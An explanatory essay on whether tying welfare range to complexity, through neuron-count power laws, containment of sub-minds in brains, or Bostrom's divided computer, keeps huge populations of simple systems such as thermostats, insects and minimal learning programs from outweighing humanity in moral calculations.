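# Scaling welfare with complexity: can it stop vast numbers of simple systems from dominating moral decisions?

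## The problem of numbers and the reply that simple systems feel little

Moral philosophers disagree about how to compare the interests of beings with very different minds. Most people accept that a dog's pain matters, and many accept the same of a crab's. There is less evidence that worms, microbes and small computer programs feel anything, and nobody has a test that settles whether they do. If an enormous number of such simple systems each have a slight chance of feeling good or bad, then on some common ways of calculating, their combined interests outweigh those of all humans, even after discounting for how slight that chance is. One reply is that such simple minds could feel so little that even a vast number of them would matter little in total. Whether this reply works depends on how fast the capacity to feel shrinks as minds get simpler, and philosophers and scientists have proposed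 several rival rules for how fast it does.

### Why a thermostat gets any chance at all

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, and turns the heating or cooling on or off. Nearly everyone believes that it feels nothing, but it is hard to say what it lacks. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, went through the main scientific models of consciousness and described, for each, a tiny network that meets its conditions. If consciousness comes from recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to earlier stages, then two neurons wired to each other have it. If it comes from a closed loop of perception and action, then a thermostat has it. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the models must be missing something. They also mention the alternative of granting every small network some "almost vanishing" consciousness.

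In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what it would be like to be a thermostat. A thermostat has three information states, one that leads to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. On the theory he was exploring, every information state comes with an experience, so the thermostat would have three distinct experiences with no further structure. He compared them to seeing only black, only white or only grey, but added that even these are far too rich. He argued that dogs and mice are plausibly conscious, that lizards and fish seem to differ from mice in degree, and that experience has no obvious place to stop as we continue down to slugs and simpler systems. Chalmers was clear that this proves nothing about thermostats. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* he also considered requirements that might exclude them. Requiring the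 ability to report an experience would exclude dogs and cats too, and a dog may well see things without being able to think about its own seeing. The essential ability, in colour vision for instance, seems to be telling things apart and using the difference to control behaviour, which a thermostat can do.

None of this shows that a thermostat feels pleasure or pain. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and a thermostat whose experiences felt neither way would have no interests to protect. So it is less likely to be sentient than to have experiences, perhaps much less likely. The case for sentience is stronger for minimal learning programs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward that makes it more or less likely to repeat them. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues from the parallel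 with reward and punishment in brains that such programs already have a very small but nonzero ethical importance. Here, "simple systems" means thermostats, small control circuits, minimal learning programs and very small organisms.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates the probability that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and answered from fixed scripts, is conscious. The model starts from a probability of one in six that a system is conscious and then updates on the evidence, separately for each of several theoretical stances. The evidence counts strongly against ELIZA under every stance. The highest result, 0.03, comes from the stance that ties consciousness to recurrent processing. Much of that figure comes from the starting point. Under that stance, the evidence cut the odds by a factor of about six and a half, so a reader who began at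 one in a thousand would end near one in 6,500. Large populations can make up for probabilities much lower than that.

### Small chances times large numbers

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each multiplied by the credence in it, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of £500 has an expected value of £5. Applying this to minds also requires a measure of how much a being can feel. The usual measure is the welfare range, which is the distance between the best and the worst that a being can feel at a time. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping humans and animals, sets out this measure and pictures welfare as water and individuals as buckets of different sizes. By convention, the human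 range is 1 and every other range is a fraction or multiple of it.

The expected weight of a whole population is then a product:

number of beings × probability that they are sentient × welfare range if they are

To take invented figures, suppose there are ten billion humans (10¹⁰), all certainly sentient, and 10²⁰ simple systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance of sentience and a welfare range a thousandth of the human one. Each simple system has an expected weight of one billionth of a person, so together they weigh 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹, ten times as much as humanity. In this case the simple systems swamp humanity, meaning they are so numerous that their summed expected welfare outweighs everyone else's. If a sceptic lowers the probability of sentience to one in a billion, their total falls to a hundredth of humanity's, but building a thousand times as many systems brings it back to 10¹¹.

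In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) imagined a citizens' panel that gave each species seats in proportion to its numbers, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience. Even with a 10 per cent likelihood and a degree of one millionth, insects would hold about a hundred seats for every human one, so the degree would have to be far lower to stop them from dominating the panel.

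The product adds up capacities, and a capacity is only what could be at stake. Comparing two actions also requires knowing how far each one moves the beings within their ranges, so the totals settle the comparison only if that share is about the same on both sides. The chances of sentience are also not independent. If one thermostat is sentient, that is presumably because some general theory is true, and then all thermostats of the same make are sentient too. A one-in-a-million credence therefore means a one-in-a-million chance that they all feel something and an overwhelming chance that the whole population counts for nothing, rather than that one thermostat in every million feels something.

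### Sebo's two conclusions

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (*Ethics, Policy & Environment*, 2023), the philosopher Jeff Sebo worked out what classical utilitarianism implies about such populations. Classical utilitarians hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain in total. Sebo's conclusions already allow for small creatures feeling less than large ones, because he assumed that animals with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare.

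Sebo's title plays on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". A population of two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seems better than one of a million people with a million units each, and four million people with 999,998 units each seems better still. Repeated often enough, this step makes the best population an immense one in which everybody has a single unit. Sebo replaced the barely happy people with ants. His "rebugnant conclusion" is that if one had to choose which population to bring about, utilitarianism would favour ants over humans, all else equal, if the ants would have more pleasure in total. O'Brien reaches a similar result in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* and adds that the strategies philosophers have used to soften Parfit's conclusion do not work for animals.

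Ants at least have a fair chance of being sentient. For microbes, whose chance is much lower, Sebo turned to a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. A mugger asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow, and you sensibly refuse. The mugger then promises more and more. If the promised sum grows faster than your trust in the promise shrinks, handing over the money eventually has the higher expected value. In "Pascal's bugging", the prize is a population of microbes, each with an astronomically low chance of sentience and an astronomically low amount of welfare if it is sentient. If the population is large enough, it takes priority over everyone else. Sebo compared this with a gamble on bringing about a vast number of happy people in the far future. The arithmetic is the same, although those people would certainly be sentient and, unlike the microbes, will probably never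 exist.

Sebo accepts both conclusions in principle. He thinks practical considerations weaken them for now, because humans know little about how to improve an insect's life and the long-run future of all sentient beings may depend on how humanity fares. In an interview, Examining Ethics' *Jeff Sebo* (2025), he agreed that his view requires at least minimal consideration for an overwhelmingly vast number of beings, but said this would be manageable. Other readers find the conclusions absurd enough to reject whatever premises lead to them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe both reactions without choosing between them.

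Sebo himself noted that one can keep the premises without concluding that the welfare of microbes outweighs that of other populations. One might say that microbes have no expected welfare, because the chance that they are sentient is exactly zero. He thought that rash, given how little anyone can know about other minds. Or one might say that microbes have some expected welfare, but so little that other populations still have more in total. Sebo found this more plausible but did not work out whether it is true. He also said that nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each, are numerous enough that "it could all add up", which suggests some doubt.

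### Unlikely to feel, feeling little, and counting for less

"Low expected welfare" can mean that microbes are unlikely to be sentient, or that they would feel very little if they were. People sometimes also use it to mean that a microbe's feelings would matter less than the same feelings in a human. Each of these claims would make a microbe count for less in moral decisions, but each needs different evidence.

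Doubt about sentience lowers the probability in the product, but how far it can do so depends on one's other beliefs. Suppose someone gives a theory like Chalmers's a one in a thousand chance of being true, and thinks that if it is true, one in ten thousand thermostat designs would have states that feel good or bad. They must then give a thermostat picked at random at least a one in ten million chance of having such states. They can't lower that probability just because the total is embarrassing.

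The claim that simple systems feel little is about their welfare range, so it can be true even if they are certainly sentient. In *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, Jim Buhler (2026) notes that one could be certain that shrimp and insects feel pain and still hold that they feel it too faintly for their numbers to give them priority. Buhler does not defend that view, but he criticizes advocates on both sides for arguing about whether small animals are sentient when their priority depends on how much they can feel. In a comment on the essay, Derek Shiller replied that a shrimp's small brain makes it "much more likely that they are not sentient at all", but does little to show that their feelings are small. If Shiller is right, a thermostat's simplicity is a good reason to doubt that it feels anything but a poor reason to think that it would feel only slightly, and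 the reply that simple systems feel little depends on the second inference.

The claim that a simple system's feelings count for less is a moral one, so no discovery about thermostats could establish it. Rethink Priorities instead assumes unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. The rival view, hierarchicalism, gives some individuals' welfare more importance than others', and Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* calls it very hard to defend. The reply that simple systems feel little doesn't depend on hierarchicalism. It accepts that a thermostat's suffering would count the same as a person's if it were equally intense, but holds that a thermostat can't suffer that intensely.

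Published figures often combine how much an animal can feel with the chance that it feels anything. Rethink Priorities' median estimate for black soldier flies, for example, is 0.013 of the human welfare range, and it already includes a discount for the chance that the flies feel nothing. Multiplying it by a probability of sentience would count that doubt twice.

### How steeply the welfare range must fall

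To keep simple systems from outweighing humans in total, the welfare range must fall by a larger factor than the numbers rise. If there are ten billion simple systems for every human, and they are certainly sentient, each must have less than a ten-billionth of the human range. Sebo had already assumed that simpler minds feel less, and that alone is not enough to prevent the problem.

A scaling law is a rule that gives the welfare range as a function of some measure of complexity. The most convenient form is a power law:

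w = (c ÷ C)^α

Here w is the welfare range, c is the system's complexity, C is the complexity of a human, and the exponent α sets how steeply welfare range rises with complexity. A being a hundredth as complex as a human would have the same welfare range as a human if α is 0, a hundredth of the human range if α is 1, and a ten-thousandth if α is 2.

Now let R be the number of simple systems for each human, and K the number of times more complex a human is than one of them. Each system has a range of 1 ÷ K^α, so the whole population weighs R ÷ K^α times as much as humanity. The two sides balance when K^α = R. Taking logarithms gives the break-even exponent:

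α* = ln R ÷ ln K

Humanity outweighs the simple systems only if the exponent is above the break-even value α*. Suppose again that there are R = 10¹⁰ simple systems per human, and that a human is 10⁸ times as complex as each. Then α* = 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. If the systems have only a probability p of being sentient, pR replaces R. With p at one in a million, α* drops to (10 − 6) ÷ 8 = 0.5.

| Exponent | Range of one system | Total, if certainly sentient (humanity = 1) | Total, with a one-in-a-million chance (humanity = 1) |
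|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.25 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |

With these figures, a welfare range proportional to complexity is too large to prevent the simple systems from dominating if they are certainly sentient, but easily small enough if their probability of sentience is one in a million. Real populations will give other thresholds. The threshold is an exponent of 1 whenever the simple systems have the same total complexity as humanity, because R then equals K.

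The formula also shows that a steeper scaling law raises the population needed for swamping but never makes swamping impossible. In the example, every tenfold increase in the number of systems raises the break-even exponent by an eighth. Even if welfare scales with the square of complexity, the simple systems outweigh humans once there are more than 10¹⁶ certainly sentient systems per human. If the systems were as numerous as in the example but only 10⁴ times simpler than a human, the break-even exponent would be 2.5, so outweighing moderately simple creatures takes a steeper law than outweighing thermostats.

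The meaning of an exponent depends on which quantities it relates. In the discussion under Buhler's essay, Vasco Grilo proposed that the welfare range multiplied by the probability of sentience, p, follows a power law in the number of neurons, and he regarded exponents from 0 to 2 as reasonable guesses. Because that product already includes p, his exponents belong with the version of the formula that leaves p out. He also noted that exponents multiply when one measure is a power of another. If welfare rose with the square of the neuron count, and the neuron count with the square root of body mass, welfare would be proportional to mass.

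"Complexity" might mean any of these measures. Chalmers, in his commentary on Lloyd, warned that complexity as such never explains anything. He argued that living things need complexity because it lets them adapt and reproduce, and that if consciousness needs it, this must be because of something complexity makes possible. Herzog and colleagues give an example that poses a problem for counting parts. They imagine ten billion neurons in a single line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no obvious reason why this line should be better able to produce consciousness than a line of three.

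## The view that welfare grows with the number of neurons

The simplest way to apply a scaling law is to measure complexity by the number of neurons. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so with an exponent of 1, a chicken has 1/390 of the human welfare range. A fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, has roughly a millionth. Few people who weigh animals' welfare this way think neurons matter in themselves. Most use the count as a proxy for something they care about that is harder to measure, and hope the two rise and fall together.

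In his book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed weighting animals' interests by neurons, which he called a "very rough heuristic". *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), a supplement to the book, argues that the count is a usable, though imperfect, proxy because philosophers often tie moral status to cognitive capacity, which plausibly correlates with the number of neurons. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, MacAskill found that humans outweigh all farmed animals by thirty to one on this measure. Carl Shulman reports on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2015) that, some years before the book, MacAskill preferred the logarithm of neural mass, which makes large and small animals nearly equal, but soon saw that it fitted his intuitions badly once he considered insects. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears suggested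 that economists could use neuron counts to estimate how much well-being different species are capable of, as they already use consumption to estimate the well-being of people. Some who use neuron counts see them as a stand-in until more precise measures are available.

### The case for counting neurons

Researchers can count neurons, unlike pleasure or pain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that neuron count tracks cognitive ability better than brain size does. The two measures can give very different comparisons between species. According to figures in an earlier post on Reflective Disequilibrium (2013), a cow's brain has about 110 times the mass of a chicken's but only about 14 times as many neurons.

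Neuron counts also seem to match what people believe about the moral value of animals. Scott Alexander asked 50 of his followers how many animals of various species equal one adult human in moral value. Slate Star Codex's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019) compares their median answers with the number of animals it takes to match the neurons in one human's cortex, the brain's outer layer. Rethink Priorities later asked 526 people the same question.

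| Animal | Number that matches one human's cortical neurons | Median answer, Slate Star Codex | Median answer, Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 4 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 2 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 50 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 50 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The match is weaker than it looks, and Alexander later partially retracted his post. The medians in the table include people who said that no number of animals would be enough. When Rethink Priorities left those people out, the median fell from 50 to 6 for cows and from 1,000 to 75 for lobsters. Individual answers also varied widely. For each species, between 14 and 33 per cent of people valued one animal as highly as one human, and between 18 and 32 per cent would not accept any number. The rank order of the species alone correlated with neuron counts about as well as the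 actual answers did. So the surveys suggest that people rank these animals in roughly the same order as neuron counts do, but they provide little evidence about how steeply value falls. A ranking by cuteness would probably also put chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp.

The lobster is the closest in the table to a simple system, and the answers for it differ most from the neuron count. Taken at face value, a median of 1,000 to 4,000 lobsters corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6 to 0.7.

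Another problem is which neurons to count. An elephant's whole brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but its cortex has only about a third as many, so the choice changes the weight given to its welfare by a factor of almost nine. In a later discussion, Adam Shriver, who reviewed the subject for Rethink Priorities, pointed out that prominent researchers such as Jaak Panksepp deny that the cortex is what matters for pleasure and pain, even in mammals. Insects have no cortex, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be.

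A more direct argument is based on the tissue that produces good and bad feelings. Peter Vallentyne argued in 2005 that humans presumably have a much greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice, because they have more of the relevant neurons, neurotransmitters and receptors. In an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik notes that humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents. Their hedonic hotspots, small regions that intensify pleasure, are also about a thousand times larger, at roughly a cubic centimetre compared with a cubic millimetre. If other species follow the same pattern, the total neuron count is a fair substitute for the number of relevant neurons. But these figures don't show whether a hotspot a thousand times larger produces pleasure a thousand times stronger.

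Robert Wiblin argues for this view with a thought experiment rather than measurements. He compares a mouse with a Mouse+, whose brain has everything the mouse's brain has plus a lot of extra machinery, so it can do everything the mouse can and much more. It would be odd if the extra machinery counted for nothing. Tomasik compares this to dominance in game theory, where one strategy does at least as well as another against every opponent and better against some. The argument doesn't show how fast welfare grows with the number of neurons. It is consistent with welfare scaling as that number raised to any power above 0, including one so small that mice and humans have almost equal welfare. And if the extra machinery is for colour vision, say, Mouse+ could be more capable without being able to suffer any more than the mouse.

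Even if more neurons mean more welfare, the claim that welfare grows in proportion to their number needs a further assumption. It assumes that if the activity of neurons produces pain, it makes no difference whether the neurons are in one human or in 390 chickens. That amounts to treating a large brain as many small ones, which is a separate theory.

### What brain research says about neurons and pain

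Shriver's review, *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, examines why more neurons might mean more moral weight. He found surprisingly little published reasoning for this link, so he reconstructed the possible arguments himself. More neurons might make an animal more intelligent, and intelligence might add moral weight. They might add subsystems with feelings of their own, a possibility he left to a separate report. They might produce more consciousness or stronger feelings. Or they might give a brain enough neurons for abilities that matter morally. Shriver asked about moral weight in general rather than welfare range alone, but he assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, so most of his points apply to both.

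Some evidence links brain size to intelligence. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, a review of how animals judge quantities, cites research that found that self-control and general cognitive ability are strongly related to absolute brain size across species. Support for a link between intelligence and moral weight is much weaker. Being good at solving problems has no obvious connection with how much a burn hurts, and most people would not discount a child's pain because the child does worse on intelligence tests. Intelligence might even reduce suffering, because a person in pain can tell themselves that it will soon be over, and many animals may be unable to do this.

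If more neurons meant stronger feelings, people with more tissue in the brain regions that process pain might be expected to feel more pain. Some of the studies Shriver collected fit this. Erpelding and colleagues found that people with a thicker primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and other bodily sensations, were more sensitive to painful heat and cold. Teutsch and colleagues found that repeated painful stimulation over eight days increased grey matter in several regions. But the most commonly reported change in chronic pain is a loss of volume in regions associated with pain, and Davis and colleagues found cortical thinning in people with irritable bowel syndrome.

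Brain activity doesn't give a simple rule either. Within one person, certain regions become more active as pain gets worse, but two people who both rate their pain eight out of ten can show very different activity in a scanner. In 2013 Wager and colleagues used machine learning to find a pattern of activity that indicated with over 90 per cent accuracy whether someone was in acute physical pain. The pattern combined higher activity in some places with lower activity in others. Shriver takes this as evidence that what neurons are doing matters more than how many are involved.

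These studies compare humans with other humans, whose brains differ little in size. If the exponent were 1, a person with 5 per cent more of the relevant neurons would feel pain 5 per cent more strongly, a difference that would hardly show up in a rating out of ten. The studies remove what looked like direct support for neuron counts, but they are not sensitive enough to show that the exponent is 0. Shriver himself notes that differences within a species are generally small compared with those between species.

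His thought experiment about redundant neurons applies more directly to simple systems. If an engineer replaces one direct connection in a network of eight neurons with a chain of five more, each of which always triggers the next, the network has 62.5 per cent more neurons but responds to every input exactly as before. Proportional weighting would still increase its weight by the same percentage. A defender of neuron counts can reply that evolution and the pruning of neurons during development leave few wholly redundant neurons in real animals, so extra neurons usually do extra work. This reply is reasonable for animals but not for machines, because engineers can add as many idle parts as they like.

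The remaining argument for neuron counts is that welfare has minimum requirements. Pain seems to need at least some representation of the body, a way to register intensity and a connection to behaviour, all of which take neurons. But Shriver argues that if those abilities are what matter, it makes more sense to look for them directly. Bees have under a million neurons, yet they can recognise an object with one sense after learning it with another, and they appear to play. A minimum would also determine only whether a system has a welfare range, while a scaling law would determine how large that range is. Doubts about whether a thermostat meets the minimum therefore belong in its probability of sentience.

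In its summary of the review, Rethink Priorities says the three strongest arguments for using neuron counts as a proxy all fail, but that the counts "cannot be dismissed entirely". Shriver recommends using them as one of several inputs, alongside evidence of particular abilities. He also thinks using them would be an improvement in fields like economics, which usually give animals no weight.

### Why the growth may be less than proportional

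Even someone who accepts that welfare grows with neuron count has reasons to expect an exponent below 1. Large animals need many neurons to run their bodies, since bigger muscles take more motor neurons and a bigger skin has more points to monitor. In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), Chittka and Niven argue that larger brains are also partly a result of the larger neurons that large animals need for basic physical reasons. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, Chittka compares bigger brains to "bigger hard drives, not necessarily better processors". Larger brains repeat the same circuits many times, which makes the senses more precise and adds detail, storage and parallel processing. Chittka and Niven think this repetition is unlikely to produce new kinds of behaviour.

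Counts of behaviour fit this view. Tomasik quotes a survey of several dozen species that counts removing dead bees from the hive and biting an intruder as separate behaviours. The insects had between 15 and 59 behaviours, and honeybee workers had the most. Moose had 22, De Brazza monkeys 44 and bottlenose dolphins 123. Some insects have far fewer neurons than a bee. *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a review, mentions a wasp with only 215 brain neurons that have a nucleus, and notes that insects of this size still fly, mate and search for hosts.

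A count of behaviours depends on what the observer treats as one behaviour, and variety of behaviour differs from strength of feeling. The evidence linking brain size to behaviour is also mixed. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* found a link between brain size and learning among bees. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, a 2026 study of octopuses, squid and their relatives, found no positive relationship between brain size and the range of behaviour, though much of the data on behaviour was missing. Perry and colleagues (2017) caution that insects may solve seemingly similar problems by simpler means than vertebrates do, in which case a long list of behaviours would reveal less about insects' minds.

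Tomasik gives further reasons for weighting small brains more heavily per neuron. A bee may devote a larger share of its neurons to pain than a human does, because so much of the human brain does things that bees can't do. The bee's abilities also had to fit into very little space, so its circuits may be less wasteful. He compares a neuron in a small brain to an employee of a start-up, who matters more to the company than one of the many people doing the same job in a large corporation.

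Tomasik suggests an exponent of 2/5 as a rough approximation. A human has about 10⁵ times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that the human matters at most 10² times as much, and (10⁵)^(2/5) = 10². Because the exponent is based on this intuition about cockroaches, it can't be used to support the intuition. This isn't a problem on Tomasik's view, since he thinks that how much weight to give a brain is a moral choice with no correct answer.

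One argument for a steeper law is that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons, which would suggest an exponent of 2. But Tomasik points out that a human neuron has on average only about 7,000 connections, a tiny fraction of those possible. If that average were the same in brains of every size, the total number of connections would grow in proportion to the number of neurons, and the exponent would again be 1.

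The choice of rule has little effect on how a chicken compares with a cow, but it greatly changes the welfare ranges of animals with very few neurons. The table gives welfare ranges as fractions of the human range, using 302 neurons for a nematode worm.

| Rule | Chicken | Fruit fly | Nematode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (exponent 2) | 0.0000065 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Proportional (exponent 1) | 0.0026 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
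| Square root (exponent 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| Tomasik's suggestion (exponent 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Logarithm | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

In Reflective Disequilibrium (2015), Shulman observed that people who propose the square root or the logarithm usually want to give cattle and pigs modestly more weight than chickens, and seldom notice that the same rule gives insects far more total weight than all farmed land animals. Most corrections to proportional weighting also increase the weight of small animals. Redundancy, bodily control and the efficiency of small brains are all reasons to think that small animals feel more than we would expect from their neuron counts, so they weaken the reply that simple systems feel too little for their numbers to matter.

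### What stands in for a neuron in a machine

A thermostat and a small learning program have no neurons. Shriver left artificial intelligence out of his review, but he noted that the approach could in principle be extended to it if neuron counts are just a measure of how much information a system can process. Extending it this way requires deciding which part or activity of a machine corresponds to a neuron, and there are many candidates.

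We can compare a human brain with an imaginary digital thermostat that has one temperature sensor and three adjustable settings. The thermostat's chip has 10,000 logic gates, the elementary circuits that combine ones and zeros, and carries out a million instructions per second. Once a minute, it compares the temperature with the target. The brain has 86 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each, which makes about 6 × 10¹⁴ connections, or synapses. For simplicity, we assume that each synapse passes on one signal per second.

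| What to count | Thermostat | Human | Thermostat's welfare range (exponent 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates as neurons | 10,000 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Instructions per second as synaptic signals | 1,000,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sensor as a neuron | 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Settings as synapses | 3 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Comparisons per second as synaptic signals | 1/60 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

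The highest figure is about four billion times the lowest, for the same device and the same exponent. Outweighing humanity would therefore take about four billion times as many thermostats if the lowest figure is right than if the highest is. An exponent of 0.4 narrows the gap to a factor of about 7,000, and an exponent of 2 widens it to more than 10¹⁹.

None of these measures is clearly the right one. Counting gates gives the digital thermostat far more weight than an old mechanical one, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a switch, although both do the same job. Shriver's chain of redundant neurons raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Counting instructions per second means that a faster chip would raise the thermostat's welfare range even if the program spent the extra time waiting. It is also questionable whether speed should count at all. If a learning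 program runs a thousand times faster, it might have a thousand times as many experiences in an hour, but the welfare range measures how good or bad it can feel at a time, and that need not change.

Tomasik considers a computer built out of Lego and a microscopic one that performs the same operations. Intuitively, he thinks they should count about equally, which suggests measuring the algorithm and ignoring the hardware. But two programs can do the same task with very different numbers of steps, and he does not think the less efficient one should count proportionally more. Counting only the steps that the task requires would mean deciding what the task is. For the thermostat, the task might be a single comparison.

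A reader of Shulman's blog objected that weighing brains by counting neurons is like weighing computers by counting bits. By that measure, a computer emulating a human brain would matter no more than one with the same number of bits running many copies of Tetris. Another reader agreed that counting neurons is not enough in general but thought it might be "a crudely useful approximation" among typical animal minds on Earth. Animal brains share an ancestry and are made of similar cells, so differences in neuron count may well correspond to differences in what the brains can do. This reasoning doesn't extend to comparing neurons with logic gates, which have no similar connection to them.

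Counting only biological neurons would give a thermostat a welfare range of zero under any positive exponent, but this assumes that only biological neurons can produce feelings. Someone who is sure of that doesn't need a scaling law, because they already give the thermostat no chance of being sentient. Anyone less than sure still needs a way to measure the thermostat in case the assumption is false.

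## The view that larger minds contain more experience

Giving a human 390 times the weight of a chicken makes more sense if a large brain contains many small minds. The human would then count for more in the way that a crowd counts for more than one person. The same idea could address the worry that vast numbers of thermostats would outweigh humans, because whatever would make a thermostat sentient may be present many times over in a human brain.

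*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* considers an objection to seeing consciousness in simple systems. Human brains have many subsystems that are arguably at least as complex as a small learning program, yet nobody notices these subsystems feeling anything. The paper replies that the subsystems may be conscious to themselves. They can't report an experience because they don't control speech or store lasting memories, but they influence the parts of the brain around them. If that is right, anyone who gives moral weight to the program should also give it to each subsystem.

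### The containment argument

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A simple circuit, such as a thermostat's, is sentient when it works alone, and has a welfare range of w.
2. A human brain contains N circuits of this kind, and no two of them share any parts.
3. A circuit that is sentient alone stays sentient, with the same range, inside a larger whole.
4. The welfare ranges of separate circuits add up.
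5. So a human brain has a total welfare range of at least N × w.

People who fear swamping accept that thermostats might be sentient, and they add up the thermostats' welfare, so they can't easily object to doing the same for circuits. But they can deny that brains contain circuits of the right kind, or that a circuit stays sentient when it becomes part of a brain.

A 1978 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block gives some support to the idea that parts keep their sentience. He imagined the people of China linked by two-way radios, each carrying out one small step of the processing in a single brain. Whether or not the whole system is conscious, the people in it are still conscious. But each person still has a complete brain, while a circuit in a brain may depend on its neighbours for everything it does. Some theories of consciousness also rule out one conscious system being part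 of another, and the argument fails on those theories.

We can work out how much the argument helps. As before, R is the number of simple systems per human and p their probability of sentience. Let q be the probability that the circuits inside brains are sentient too, given that the free-standing ones are. If we count the person's own welfare range as 1 and add the circuits to it, then:

weight of simple systems ÷ weight of humanity = R·p·w ÷ (1 + p·q·N·w)

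This ratio is below R ÷ (q·N) whatever the values of p and w. So humanity outweighs the simple systems whenever there are fewer than q·N of them per person, even if simple systems feel as much as people do.

The earlier example had 10¹⁰ simple systems per human, with a one-in-a-million chance of sentience. If each system had the full human range, they would outweigh humanity by 10,000 to one on the ordinary calculation. If a human brain contains 10⁸ circuits like them, and those circuits certainly keep their sentience, the ratio falls to 99 to one. If q, the chance that the circuits keep their sentience, is only 5 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1,700 to one. Containment therefore helps most when simple systems feel a lot, which is when the reply that they feel little is no use. But it doesn't help enough in this example, because simple systems still outweigh humanity. It would be enough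 if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons were a circuit of the relevant kind and certainly kept its sentience, because simple systems could then have at most an eighth of humanity's weight.

The argument also implies that the person who talks and makes plans can account for very little of a human brain's moral weight. In the example where the ratio is 99, each brain has an expected weight of 101, and that person accounts for only 1.

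### Bostrom's divided computer

Counting the minds inside a brain requires a way to tell one mind from two. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, approached this by asking how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel the same. On the rival view, Unification, there is one experience with two physical bases.

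Unification would nearly solve the thermostat problem. If a thermostat can have only the three experiences that Chalmers described, then a trillion thermostats would have three experiences between them. But Unification also implies that copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world. Bostrom points out that if the universe is infinite, which he considers likely based on cosmological data, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere already. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any new pain. He finds this unacceptable and adopts Duplication, which requires counting identical thermostats separately.

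To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagined a computer running a program that produces conscious experience. He changes its copper wires in stages:

1. The computer runs normally, with signals passing along each wire.
2. He draws an imaginary plane lengthwise through each wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. He slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. He pulls the two halves of every wire apart.

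After Bostrom has done the same to the memory and the logic gates, there are two computers running the same program and, given Duplication, two streams of experience. He concludes that the insulation created the second stream, because an imaginary plane can't have done so and moving two insulated machines apart shouldn't matter. Before the insulation was added, no current crossed the plane, but some would have if something had blocked one half of a wire. With the insulation in place, the two halves work independently and could respond to different inputs.

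Tomasik describes a rival reading, on which dividing the computer by sliding insulation into a place where no current flows seems too small a change to double the amount of experience. If the amount stays the same, each half must have half the experience of the original computer, so a machine with wires twice as thick has twice as much experience. Tomasik leans towards Bostrom's verdict, but he cites Almond, who holds that a mind has more value if it runs on a more redundant machine.

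The rival reading supports weighting systems by their physical mass. A human brain, at about 1.4 kilograms, would then have only ten times the moral weight of a 140-gram thermostat, so eleven such thermostats would outweigh it. Tomasik adds that a thing's value depends on how its matter is arranged now, not on how many smaller minds someone could make out of it.

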